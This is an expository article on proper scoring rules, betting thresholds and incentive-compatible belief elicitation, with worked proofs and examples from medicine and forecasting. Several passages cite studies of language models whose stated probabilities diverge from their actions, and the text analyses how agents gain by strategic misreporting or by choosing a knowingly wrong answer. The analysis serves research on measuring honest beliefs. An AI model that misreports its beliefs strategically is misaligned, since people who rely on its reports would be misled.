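# Honest belief reports and the actions that maximise expected value

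## Belief, action and report in a simple decision

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose when it does not know what will happen. The agent's belief is the probability it gives to an uncertain event, whether or not it ever states that probability (philosophers call this a credence). The agent can also take an action whose payoff depends on the event, such as buying insurance, and make a report, which is the probability or answer it states when asked. Others can observe both the action and the report.

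Nobody can observe a belief directly, so we have to infer it from actions or reports. The case for using actions goes back to *Truth and probability*, an essay that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926 and that was published after his death (Ramsey, 1931). Ramsey argued that the odds at which a person will bet measure how strongly that person believes something. Reports are easier to collect, but an agent may gain by stating a number it does not believe. Economists try to remove that temptation with a proper scoring rule, a payment under which no other report has a higher expected value than the honest one.

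### One bet and its threshold

An agent can accept or decline a single bet on an event. If it accepts, it gains r points when the event happens and loses 1 point when it does not. Declining gives 0 points either way. The agent believes the event will happen with probability p.

The expected value of an action is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For the bet this is

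p × r − (1 − p) × 1 = p(1 + r) − 1.

Declining has an expected value of exactly 0. A risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about expected value and not about how spread out the payoffs are, should therefore accept when p(1 + r) − 1 is greater than 0. Adding 1 to both sides and dividing by 1 + r gives

accept if p > 1/(1 + r).

The quantity 1/(1 + r) is the decision threshold, the probability above which one action has a higher expected value than the other. At the threshold, the two actions have the same expected value. The threshold is 50% only when r = 1, so the rule "bet on it if it is more likely than not" is right only at even odds.

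Now let r = 4, so the threshold is 1/5, or 20%, and let the agent's belief be 30%. The bet has an expected value of 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points. Over a hundred such bets, if the event happens thirty times, the agent wins 120 points, loses 70 and finishes 50 ahead. If asked whether the event will happen, the same agent will answer "probably not". Both that answer and the decision to bet are correct given its belief.

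The expected value also equals (1 + r) × (p − threshold), which here is 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 points. It grows as the belief rises above the threshold, so a wrong choice close to the threshold loses almost no expected value. For example, an agent with a belief of 21% that turns down the bet at r = 4 gives up 0.05 points in expectation.

### The same threshold in medicine and weather forecasting

Many real decisions have the same structure as this bet. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, consider a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who has a disease with probability p. Treating a sick patient brings a profit P and treating a healthy one causes a loss L, so the doctor should treat when pP is greater than (1 − p)L, that is, when p is above L/(L + P). With L = 1 and P = r, this threshold is 1/(1 + r), as in the bet. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*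 (2026) starts from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Its threshold is the cost of a needless treatment divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a missed case. If a missed case costs r times as much as a needless treatment, the threshold is again 1/(1 + r).

Forecasters call their version the cost-loss model. Protection costs C and prevents a loss of L if the event happens. The expected cost of doing nothing is pL, so protection is the better choice when p is above C/L. (Compared with doing nothing, someone who protects gains L − C if the event happens and loses C if it does not, so r is (L − C)/C, and 1/(1 + r) equals C/L.) *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the model to an answer that has a 30% chance of containing a fault and could be reviewed before release. Review is the better choice if it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%. *Quantile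 forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of a 10% forecast of rain. Users whose cost-loss ratio is below 10% should take precautions and the rest should not, even if they all fully believe the forecast.

The threshold for acting can be very low. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England and Wales, uses a 3% risk that the patient's symptoms come from cancer as its threshold for recommending urgent referral, with some exceptions. Few recommendations in its previous guideline went below 5%. A doctor who thinks "this is almost certainly not cancer" may therefore be right to refer the patient urgently. If 3% is treated as the break-even point of a bet, missing a cancer is about 32 times as bad as making a needless referral, compared with 19 times at 5%. NICE did not start from such a ratio, however. Its guideline group chose 3% after considering the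 financial cost and clinical drawbacks of referring more people.

Because the threshold for acting comes from the payoffs, improving a forecast does not determine where the threshold should be. Rousson and Zumbrunn illustrate this with data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study. They built a model to predict death from coronary heart disease within 30 years and found that a predicted risk of 0.306 was the best cutoff by a common measure of diagnostic accuracy. This cutoff worked well for a doctor whose weighing of benefits and harms gave a threshold near 0.306. As the doctor's threshold moved away from that figure, the cutoff soon did worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

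### What an observer can learn from a choice

The best action therefore need not back the most likely outcome. It can also be best to decline a bet on a likely event. An agent that is 90% sure of an event should decline a bet that pays only 0.05 points for each point at risk, because the threshold for accepting is about 95%. An observer who assumes that an agent accepts a bet if and only if it expects the event to happen will misread both agents.

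A single choice shows only which side of the threshold the belief lies on. If a risk-neutral agent accepts at r = 4, its belief is at least 20%, but it could be 21% or 99%. To learn more, the observer has to offer bets at other odds. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses bets of this kind, with gains of 2, 4, 9 and 19 points against a loss of 1, on questions such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. The table shows how a risk-neutral agent with a belief of 30% would respond to the four bets.

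| Gain r | Threshold | Expected value at a belief of 30% | Best choice | What the observer knows so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 5.0 | Accept | Belief is at least 5% |
| 9 | 10% | 2.0 | Accept | Belief is at least 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.5 | Accept | Belief is at least 20% |
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.1 | Decline | Belief is between 20% and 33.3% |

The agent's belief lies between the thresholds of the last bet it accepts and the first it declines. More bets within that range narrow it. The same agent would accept at r = 3 (threshold 25%) and at r = 2.5 (threshold 28.6%), which leaves a range of less than five percentage points. An observer who can choose the odds can halve the range each time by placing the new threshold t in the middle of it, setting r to (1 − t)/t. Seven bets are enough to get the range below one percentage point. In the later bets, however, accepting and declining differ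 very little in expected value. At r = 2.5 the agent gains only 0.05 points on average by accepting, which may not be enough to make it think carefully.

The choice of odds also limits what the observer can learn. All four bets in the table have thresholds at or below one third, so the observer cannot use them to tell a belief of 40% from near certainty. Extra actions can reveal some of what extra bets would. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the doctor can withhold treatment, treat at once, or run a test first. Two thresholds on the probability of disease separate these options, and a doctor who orders the test shows that the probability lies between the two.

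All of these inferences rest on assumptions. The agent's belief must stay the same from one bet to the next, and someone must eventually be able to settle each bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* point out that a bet cannot draw out a probability for a claim that nobody can verify. The agent must also take the points at face value and be risk-neutral. Suppose it counts a gain of 4 points as only twice as good as a loss of 1 point is bad. Its threshold at r = 4 is then one third, so it declines the bet if its belief is 30%. An observer who assumes risk neutrality will wrongly conclude that its belief is below 20%.

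Such departures do occur. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, worth 10 tokens on average. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was indifferent between the gamble and about 7.6 tokens for certain, so it was risk-averse and would give up some expected value to avoid the gamble. The researchers point out that an agent may also prefer the sure amount because it has little use for a larger one. Choices alone do not readily distinguish this from a dislike of risk.

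### Sincere, accurate, calibrated and strategic reports

A report can be good or bad in several ways, which people often confuse. The examples below concern a weather forecaster who states a probability of rain each morning.

| Kind of report | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Equal to the agent's belief | She believes 30% and says 30%, whatever the weather then does. |
| Accurate | Close to what happens | She says 90% and it rains. |
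| Calibrated | In line, over many reports, with how often the events occur | On the days when she says 30%, it rains about 30% of the time. |
| Strategic | Different from the belief because the agent gains by it | She believes 30% but says 60%, since her employer blames her only for unexpected rain. |

Sincerity depends on whether a report matches the reporter's belief, while accuracy and calibration depend on how reports compare with the world. A sincere report can therefore be badly wrong. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a decision maker may hold inaccurate or miscalibrated beliefs in good faith. A strategic report can also be more accurate than an honest one, so a good track record does not prove sincerity. For example, if it rains on the day the forecaster believes the chance is 30% but reports 60%, her report is closer to what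 happened than an honest one would have been.

A forecaster can also be better calibrated than another but less accurate. If it rains on two of four days, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster, who says 80% before each wet day and 20% before each dry one, is closer to the truth every day. But she is miscalibrated, because it rains on all of her 80% days and none of her 20% days. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes cite the philosopher James Joyce for the general point, which leads some authors to consider calibration a poor measure of the quality of beliefs.

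Some reports are neither sincere nor strategic. An agent may misspeak, round carelessly or lack a good way of turning a vague belief into a number. Yamin and colleagues raise the possibility that the later stages of training teach a language model to state systematically distorted probabilities. Such reports would differ from whatever governs the model's decisions, but that difference alone would not show that the model gained anything from the distortion.

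### Divergence between report and action

Divergence is a mismatch between the action an agent takes and the action that would be best if its report were its true belief. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a language model that puts an event at 60% and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. The threshold for accepting at those odds is 33.3%, and at the stated probability the bet's expected value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points, so refusing it diverges from the report. An agent that says 30% and accepts at 4:1 odds shows no divergence, even though it is betting on an event it reports as unlikely.

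A false report does not always lead to actions that conflict with it. At r = 4, the forecaster who believes 30% and says 60% accepts a bet on rain, because both numbers are above the 20% threshold. Someone who really believed 60% would do the same. At r = 2, the threshold falls between the two numbers, so she declines and her action no longer matches her report. *Every pooling rule has its world* gives the equivalent result for forecasts, that a wrong probability adds to the user's costs only where it leads to a different action than the right probability would. An action that matches a report at a single set of odds is therefore weak evidence that the report is sincere.

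A divergence between report and action can have several sources. The observer may have the payoffs wrong. In an example from Yamin and colleagues, a medical system that asks a patient no further questions may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may give weight to not bothering the patient. The agent may avoid or seek risk, so its threshold differs from the one the observer calculated. The choice or the report may be noisy, especially near the threshold, where the options have similar expected value. The agent's belief may also change between the choice and the report, because it gets new information or thinks further. When Smolin and Wilder had two language models reason about the same case several times before stating a probability, about half of the variation in the answers was associated with differences in the preceding reasoning. Finally, the agent may intend to mislead. Deception,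 as Smolin and Wilder note, requires knowingly misleading someone, and a mismatch between report and action does not by itself establish what the agent knew or wanted.

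## Proofs about paying for an honest probability

An agent's choice on a single bet shows only whether its probability is above or below the bet's threshold. A proper scoring rule gives the agent a reason to report its exact probability. This is easiest to see when the report determines which bets the agent takes from a series with different thresholds.

### A report that places bets

Suppose a ticket pays 1 point if an event happens and nothing otherwise. To a risk-neutral agent with belief p, the ticket is worth p points, so the agent should buy it at any price below p and refuse it at any price above. (A ticket at price t is a bet with threshold t, since the buyer gains 1 − t or loses t.) Now suppose the agent reports a probability q, which serves as an instruction to buy the ticket at every price below q. The organiser draws a price x at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally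 likely. The agent buys the ticket for x points if x is below q, and otherwise there is no sale.

Each price x below q contributes p − x to the agent's expected payoff. Adding up these contributions over all prices from 0 to q gives

pq − q²/2.

The slope of this expression in q is p − q. It is positive when the report is below the belief and negative when it is above, so the expected payoff is highest at q = p.

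The same conclusion follows without calculus. Suppose the agent believes the probability is 30% but reports 40%. If the price is below 0.30 or above 0.40, the outcome is the same as with an honest report. If the price is between the two, the agent pays more for a ticket than it thinks the ticket is worth. If it reports 20% instead, it misses tickets priced between 0.20 and 0.30, which it thinks are worth more than their price. The report affects whether the agent buys but not the price it pays, so it gains nothing by bidding low.

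Economists call this the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, after the researchers who published it in 1964 as a way to find the price a person truly puts on something. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) surveys it alongside other ways of paying people to report their beliefs, and traces its use for probabilities back to Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti.

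The organiser can also skip the random price and pay the average result directly. That is q − q²/2 if the event happens and −q²/2 if it does not. Doubling both payments leaves the best report unchanged. So does adding 1 point whenever the event fails to happen, because the agent gets that point whatever it reports. The payments are then

1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens, and 1 − q² if it does not.

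The agent starts with 1 point and loses the square of its error. This is the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score after Brier's 1950 paper on judging weather forecasts, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*.

### Every proper rule is a mixture of threshold decisions

The organiser can make some prices more likely to be drawn than others. Let m(t) be the weight on price t. The slope of the expected payoff is now (p − q) × m(q). The weight cannot be negative, so moving the report towards the agent's belief never lowers the expected payoff, and honesty is still a best choice. It is the only best choice if every interval of prices carries some weight. If no price between 40% and 60% could be drawn, an agent with a belief of 50% would lose nothing by reporting 45%.

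The converse is harder to prove. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) showed that, under some technical conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has this form, apart from amounts that do not depend on the report. A proper scoring rule is therefore a weighted mixture of threshold decisions, and an honest report is the one number that makes all of those decisions correct given the agent's beliefs.

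Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, uses this theorem to explain why an agent might care about the accuracy of its beliefs. In his example, Alice should take an umbrella if her belief in rain is above 2/5. After rescaling, she loses 3/5 if she leaves it at home and it rains, and 2/5 if she carries it on a dry day. Before she knows which decisions she will face, she can average these losses over all the thresholds that might come up, giving more weight to more likely or higher-stakes decisions. The average is a proper scoring rule, so choosing a rule amounts to choosing how much each decision matters. The quadratic rule weights all thresholds equally.

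### The convexity characterisation

Leonard Savage's 1971 work gives a second description of proper rules. Healy's lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, introduce it with a menu of three options: $100 if the event happens, $100 if it does not, or $75 for certain. Plotted against the agent's belief, the expected values of these options form a rising line, a falling line and a flat one. A risk-neutral agent picks whichever line is highest at its belief. It bets against the event when its belief is below 25%, takes the sure $75 between 25% and 75%, and bets on the event above 75%. Adding more bets to the menu can divide the range of beliefs more finely. With a separate bet for every possible report, the upper edge of the lines becomes a smooth curve that bends upwards.

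A scoring rule is a menu of this kind. Write S(q, 1) for the payment after report q if the event happens and S(q, 0) for the payment if it does not. For a fixed report q, the expected payment is

p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0),

which is a straight line in the belief p. Let G(p) be the expected payment to an agent that believes p and says so. If the rule is proper, G(p) is the highest of all the lines at p, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. The line for report q touches this edge at q, because q is the best report for an agent that believes q.

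The argument also runs backwards. Start with any smooth convex curve G and draw its tangent at q. Pay the height of the tangent at p = 1 if the event happens and its height at p = 0 if it does not:

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q) × G′(q), and S(q, 0) = G(q) − q × G′(q),

where G′ is the slope of the curve. A convex curve lies on or above each of its tangents, so an agent that believes p but reports q gets a point on the tangent at q, which cannot be higher than G(p). If the curve has no straight stretches, the tangent at q is strictly lower everywhere except at q, and the rule is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved a general version that covers forecasts of many outcomes and of continuous quantities such as temperature.

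The ticket scheme corresponds to G(p) = p²/2. Its tangent at q has height pq − q²/2 at belief p, which is the payoff derived above. The gap between the curve and the tangent at p is (p − q)²/2, the expected payoff lost by reporting q instead of p. The weight m(t) on a threshold is the rate at which the slope of G changes at t, which connects the two descriptions of proper rules. A kink in the curve corresponds to a single decision with a large weight, and a straight stretch corresponds to a range of thresholds with zero weight.

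### The quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules

The literature mostly uses three strictly proper rules. In the table, q₁, q₂ and so on are the probabilities reported for each outcome, and outcome i is the one that happens. The last two columns give the expected loss from overstating the probability of a yes-or-no event by ten percentage points. The rules use different scales, so the losses can be compared only within a row.

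| Rule | Score | Weight on threshold t (two outcomes) | Cost of saying 60% at a belief of 50% | Cost of saying 11% at a belief of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2qᵢ − (q₁² + q₂² + …) | Constant | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Logarithmic | ln qᵢ | 1/[t(1 − t)] | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Spherical | qᵢ/√(q₁² + q₂² + …) | 1/[t² + (1 − t)²]^(3/2) | 0.014 | 0.006 |

With two outcomes, the quadratic score in the table is twice the earlier one, minus 1 point. Some authors reverse all the signs and treat scores as penalties to minimise. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, find this convention in most recent work.

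Under the logarithmic rule, an agent that believes an event has probability p and reports q expects a score of p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q). The slope of this with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, where the expected score is highest. With three or more possible outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only smooth proper rule, apart from rescaled versions, whose score depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that happened. Its scores have no lower limit, however. An agent that reports 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity, a penalty that is impossible to collect. Organisers can cap the loss, but as Schlag and colleagues note, the capped rule is no longer strictly proper.

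The suitable rule depends on which decisions the probability will be used for. Levinstein compares a belief of 1% that his house will burn down this year with a belief of 0.01%. The difference matters a good deal when he is choosing insurance, so the logarithmic rule, which puts heavy weight near 0 and 1, is roughly right. It is only roughly right because he would act the same way on a chance of one in a million as on one in ten million. For rain, he expects most of his decisions to depend on whether his belief is above or below about 50%, where the spherical rule puts the most weight. All three rules make honesty optimal, but they penalise a given error by different amounts, so changing the rule can reverse the ranking of two imperfect forecasters.

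### Why paying for the right answer is not enough

The simplest scheme awards 1 point for a correct yes-or-no answer. An agent with belief p expects p points from "yes" and 1 − p from "no", so it says "yes" if p is above 50%. It has no reason to give the answer it thinks less likely, but beliefs of 51% and 99% produce the same answer. In terms of thresholds, all the weight is at 50%. Gneiting and Raftery class this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper. With several possible outcomes, it elicits only the most likely one. An agent that gives three candidates 40%, 35% and 25% chances of winning will name the first, and the organiser cannot tell that the agent thinks this candidate will probably lose.

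Asking for a probability does not help if the payment rewards exaggeration. Suppose an agent believes an event has probability p and reports q, and the organiser pays q if the event happens and 1 − q if it does not. The expected payment is (1 − p) + q(2p − 1), which is linear in q. If p is above 50%, the expected payment rises with q, so the best report is 100%. An agent that believes 60% expects 0.52 points from reporting 60% and 0.60 from reporting 100%, so this linear rule is improper.

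The same flaw can make a scoring rule a bad measure of accuracy as well as a bad incentive. Levinstein imagines drawing one ball from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball, and measures error by the absolute distance between each belief and the truth. Someone who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a total error of 4/3 whichever ball is drawn. Someone who gives each colour a probability of zero has a total error of only 1, even though one of the colours must be drawn.

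Paying a forecaster whatever the decision-maker would earn by acting on the forecast turns any decision problem into a proper scoring rule. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, give the example of a traveller who can ride or walk. Riding has a payoff of 4 in any weather, while walking has a payoff of 10 if it is clear and 2 if it snows. Walking has the higher expected payoff if the chance of snow is below 75%. A forecaster paid in this way has no reason to mislead the traveller, but also no reason to distinguish a 10% chance of snow from a 70% one, because walking is better in both cases.

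One advantage of a crude rule, such as payment for the right answer, is that it can give the agent more reason to gather information. Suppose an agent starts at 50% and could do research that would move its belief to either 20% or 80%. Under the quadratic rule with payments between 0 and 1, the research raises its expected payment from 0.75 to 0.84. Under payment for the right answer, the increase is from 0.50 to 0.80, more than three times as large. Wang and Yu report more generally that, among proper rules with a fixed range of payments, a rule with a single threshold at the agent's starting belief gives the strongest incentive to gather information. An organiser who wants both research effort and a precise probability therefore has to compromise.

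### How flat the incentive is

Under the ticket scheme, a misreport of size d costs d²/2 of the stake on average. On a ticket that pays $10, being off by 0.1 costs 5 cents and being off by 0.3 costs 45 cents. Small misreports cost little because they change the outcome only if the random price falls between the report and the belief, which is unlikely, and because at those prices the ticket is worth nearly what it costs. Single bets close to the threshold had the same weakness.

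Even a minor outside interest can therefore shift the report. Suppose the ticket pays $10 and the agent's employer likes high forecasts, so that each extra percentage point is worth 1 cent to the agent. The agent then does best by reporting ten percentage points above its belief, which gains it 10 cents' worth of goodwill and loses it 5 cents in expected winnings.

Changing the formula cannot remove the problem of weak incentives. The version of the quadratic rule with payments between 0 and 1 doubles the cost of a ten-point misreport to 0.01, and no proper rule with the same range of payments does better at every belief. This is because the slope of the curve G at q is the difference between the two payments, S(q, 1) − S(q, 0), so it can only rise from −1 to 1. The quadratic rule spreads this rise evenly. Any other rule's curve must bend less somewhere, as both Healy and Schlag and colleagues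 show, and misreports cost less there. The organiser can pay more or concentrate the incentive around beliefs that seem likely. The laboratory tests described later address whether people notice incentives this weak.

### Risk aversion pulls reports towards 50%

All the proofs so far assume the agent wants to maximise expected points. If the points are money and the agent is risk-averse, the honest report may not be its best choice.

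Suppose the agent values a payment of x at √x, so that four times the money is only twice as good. It believes an event has an 80% chance and faces the quadratic rule, scaled so that the highest payment is $10. Its expected utility is proportional to

0.8 × √(1 − (1 − q)²) + 0.2 × √(1 − q²).

This is highest at about q = 0.74. An honest report would pay $9.60 if the event happens and $3.60 if it does not, while reporting 74% would pay about $9.32 or $4.52. The agent gives up 28 cents in the likely case to gain 92 cents in the unlikely one, for an expected loss of only 4 cents. The report is strategic, but it insures the agent against the lower payment, and the agent need not care what anyone else concludes from it.

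Setting the slope of expected utility to zero gives a general formula. The odds that the agent reports, q/(1 − q), equal the odds it believes, p/(1 − p), multiplied by

u′(payment if the event happens) / u′(payment if it does not),

where u′ is the value of an extra dollar at that payment. For a report above 50%, the payment is larger if the event happens, an extra dollar is worth less to a risk-averse agent then, and the ratio is below 1. In the example it is about 0.70, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into odds of 2.8 to 1. For beliefs below 50% the pull is upwards, and at exactly 50% there is none. An agent that seeks risk exaggerates instead.

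The direction of the distortion depends on the scheme. One version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method gives the agent a ticket that pays $10 if the event happens and asks for the lowest sum it would accept in exchange. At a belief of 80%, the agent with square-root utility would accept $6.40, because √6.40 equals 0.8 × √10, and an organiser who assumes risk neutrality will infer a belief of 64%. At a belief of 20%, the agent would accept 40 cents, and the organiser will infer 4%. The quadratic rule pulls low reports up towards 50%, while this method pushes them down, although the two are equivalent for a risk-neutral agent.

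If the organiser knows the agent's utility function, they can adjust the payments to make honesty optimal again. For example, paying an agent with square-root utility the square of each score makes its utility equal to the score itself. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, shows that this adjustment is not enough if the agent also distorts probabilities. An agent that treats an 80% chance of the better outcome as though it were 70% will report 70%.

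The organiser usually does not know the agent's utility function. Schlag and colleagues cite a proof that, in that case, no scheme with fixed money payments makes honesty optimal for every agent. Ramsey suggested keeping the stakes small, and Savage thought it tolerable to assume risk neutrality for moderate sums. But small stakes do not help with the agent above if its utility depends only on the payment. Dividing every payment by 100 divides all of its utilities by 10, so the best report stays at 74%. Researchers can also measure attitudes to risk separately and correct the reports afterwards, but this needs extra data and often a model of how the agent chooses. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, note that theorists who propose ways of recovering beliefs stress how strong the additional assumptions have to be.

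### Paying in chances of a prize

The binarized scoring rule avoids the problem by paying either a fixed prize or a smaller amount, which can be zero, so that the report affects only the chance of winning the prize. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, implement it by comparing the agent's error with a random number. For a reported probability q, the error can be (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. The organiser draws a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and awards the prize if the error is smaller than that number. The chance of winning is therefore 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. These probabilities are the same as the payments under the quadratic rule.

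Let the agent's utility be u(W) with the prize and u(0) without it. Its expected utility is

u(0) + [u(W) − u(0)] × [p(1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p)(1 − q²)].

The first square bracket does not depend on the report and is positive as long as the agent prefers winning to losing. The second bracket is the overall chance of winning, which is highest at q = p whatever the shape of u. The agent that believes 80% wins with probability 84% if it reports 80% and 83.6% if it reports 74%, so it now prefers honesty despite its square-root utility. The same conversion works for any proper rule with bounded scores, which excludes the logarithmic rule.

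An agent need not maximise expected utility to report honestly. Someone who treats an 84% chance as if it were 75% will still choose the honest report, provided they always prefer a higher overall chance of winning to a lower one.

This proof also relies on assumptions, most importantly that the agent combines its uncertainty about the event with the chances set by the random draw, multiplying and adding them as in the formula. Healy calls this subjective-objective reduction. In the example, an honest report gives a 96% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 36% chance if it does not. An agent that fails to merge these into a single 84%, and dislikes the gap between them, may again hedge, this time over chances instead of dollars, by reporting 74%, which gives chances of 93% and 45%.

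Misreporting can also look tempting to an agent that does not do the calculation. At a belief of 5%, raising the report to 25% lowers the overall chance of winning by four percentage points. Yet it raises the chance from 9.75% to 43.75% if the event happens, and lowers it only from 99.75% to 93.75% if it does not. The overall chance falls because the event has a probability of only 5%. Under every strictly proper rule, a slightly higher report near a belief of 5% must gain 19 times as much if the event happens as it loses if it does not, or honesty would not be optimal.

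Returning to the random price removes the need to combine the two kinds of chance. Healy describes a list of 100 rows. In row k, the agent chooses between the prize if the event happens and the prize with a probability of k%. A report of q means taking the bet on the event in every row up to q and the known chance in every row after that. The organiser then draws one row and carries out the choice made there. Treating the rows as a continuous range, the overall chance of winning is

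pq + (1 − q) × (1 + q)/2 = 1/2 + pq − q²/2,

which is the payoff from the ticket scheme plus a constant. The incentive is just as flat as before, with a ten-point misreport costing half a percentage point of the chance to win. But the agent only has to pick the option it prefers in each row and understand that a worse choice in some rows cannot leave it better off.

The list shows which known chance the agent values as much as a bet on the event. If the agent dislikes bets with unknown odds, it will switch to the known chance early, and the list will understate its belief. Its numbers for an event and its opposite may even add up to less than 100%.

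Both schemes also assume that the prize is worth the same to the agent whether or not the event happens. A farmer who thinks there is a 20% chance of drought might value the prize twice as much in a drought as in a good year. Under the binarized rule, her best report then has odds of 2 × (0.2/0.8), or 1 to 2. She reports about 33% instead of 20% because the higher report gives her a better chance of winning the prize if there is a drought.

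## Proofs about asking for a belief without changing the choice

The farmer overstates the chance of drought because she has a stake in the weather. An organiser who pays an agent for an action as well as a report gives the agent a similar stake. The agent then chooses the action and the report together, and the most profitable pair may include a dishonest report, a worse action or both.

### Hedging between a bet and a guess

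Suppose an agent earns 10 points for betting on the right side of a yes-or-no event and another 10 for guessing the outcome correctly. It believes the event has a 60% chance of happening and, like the risk-averse agent in the last section, values x points at √x.

| Plan | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Expected payment | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the event, guess "yes" | 20 | 0 | 12 | 2.68 |
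| Bet on the event, guess "no" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.16 |

The agent prefers the second plan and gives up 2 points on average to be sure of 10. This is hedging, which *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) defines broadly as a plan that is best for two tasks combined but reports the belief dishonestly. The agent could also guarantee 10 points by betting against the event and guessing "yes", so an observer who sees the bet and the guess disagree cannot tell which reflects the belief.

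Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, work through this case for a game in which two players earn money if they choose the same action, and each also guesses what the other will do. A player with square-root utility hedges if a certain payoff of 10 is worth more to them than a probability p of getting 20. This holds when √10 > p × √20, or when p is below 1/√2 (about 71%).

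Hedging is harder to spot when the agent reports a probability. Suppose the organiser asks for a probability instead of a guess and pays for it by the quadratic rule, scaled to a maximum of 10 points. Without the bet, risk aversion would lower the agent's report from 60% to about 58%. With the bet, the agent reports about 50%, because a lower report pays more if the bet loses. It still bets on the event, so only the report is wrong here. Hedging can also change the action. As Blanco and colleagues point out, someone deciding whether to trust a stranger with money may take the risk only because a pessimistic report will pay them if the stranger keeps the money.

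Experimenters often try to limit hedging by paying much less for the report than for the action. Blanco and colleagues object that this cannot remove the problem entirely and weakens the reason to report carefully. It can even make the report worse. If a correct guess earns the agent above only 1 point, guessing "no" has an expected utility of 2.30 and guessing "yes" 1.99. The agent now hedges at any belief up to about 87%, because a single point is worth a lot to it when the bet has lost and very little when the bet has won. (The effect would be weaker for an agent that also counted its other income.)

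### Paying for one task at random

The usual remedy is to toss a coin after the agent has finished both tasks and pay for only one of them. A payment from the guess then can't make up for a losing bet. The organiser can double each prize to 20 points to keep the average payment the same. Betting on the event and guessing "yes" wins 20 points with probability 60%. Backing opposite sides wins 20 points with probability 50%, the average of 60% and 40%. Any agent that prefers a better chance of the same prize will choose the first plan, however risk-averse it is.

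Azrieli, Chambers and Healy proved in *Incentives in Experiments* (2018) that paying for one randomly drawn task is essentially the only incentive-compatible way to pay an agent who does several tasks, if the organiser assumes only statewise monotonicity. This means that the agent prefers an arrangement that gives it something better under one result of the draw and nothing worse under any other. Paying for every task requires assuming instead that the agent's favourite choices in the separate tasks also make up its favourite combination, which is false when the agent hedges.

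Statewise monotonicity is weaker than risk neutrality, but it can fail. An agent that backs opposite sides in its bet and its guess will be right in exactly one of them, so the coin gives it a known 50% chance of the prize. If it bets and guesses the same way, its chance depends on a belief it may not trust. An agent that dislikes unknown odds may prefer the known 50%, which Blanco and colleagues call pseudo-hedging. How the choices are presented may also matter. According to *Separated Decisions*, random payment for a list of choices became incentive-compatible again when the rows appeared on separate screens in random order.

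The method also assumes that the agent cannot affect which tasks it faces. In *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2026) point out that a question about the agent's own action breaks this assumption, because the agent chooses what the question will be about.

### Choosing the action that is easier to predict

A risk-neutral agent can choose action A, which gives 1 point half the time and nothing otherwise, or action B, which always gives 0.45 points. The agent then predicts its payoff and earns a further 1 point minus the squared error of the prediction.

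After choosing A, its best prediction is 0.5. The actual payoff is 0 or 1, so the squared error is always 0.25 and the prediction scores 0.75, for an expected total of 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. After choosing B, it can predict 0.45 and be exactly right, for a total of 0.45 + 1 = 1.45. It therefore chooses B, although A has the higher expected payoff.

The prediction is honest, so checking it against the result will not reveal the distortion. An observer who assumes that the agent simply chose the better action will wrongly conclude that it expected no more than 0.45 from A.

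The expected squared error of an honest prediction is the variance of the payoff, so the agent in effect maximises its expected payoff minus the variance. *How to Ask for Belief Statistics without Distortion?* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes this general tendency to choose actions with less variable payoffs. Tossing a coin to decide which of the two payments to make does not remove the tendency, because it halves both totals, to 0.625 for A and 0.725 for B, and the agent still chooses B. Paying in chances of a prize does not help either, since the agent is already risk-neutral. The agent would choose A if the organiser cut the payment for the prediction to less than a fifth of its size, but any positive payment will distort the choice between some pair of actions with close enough expected payoffs.

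Confidence questions on a test can have the same effect. Suppose an agent has ruled out one of four possible answers and gives the others probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The right answer earns 1 point, and the quadratic rule awards up to 2 more points for the reported probability of being right. If the agent gives the most likely answer and reports 40%, its expected total is 0.4 + 2 × 0.76 = 1.92 points. If it gives the answer it has ruled out and reports 0%, it earns 2 points for certain.

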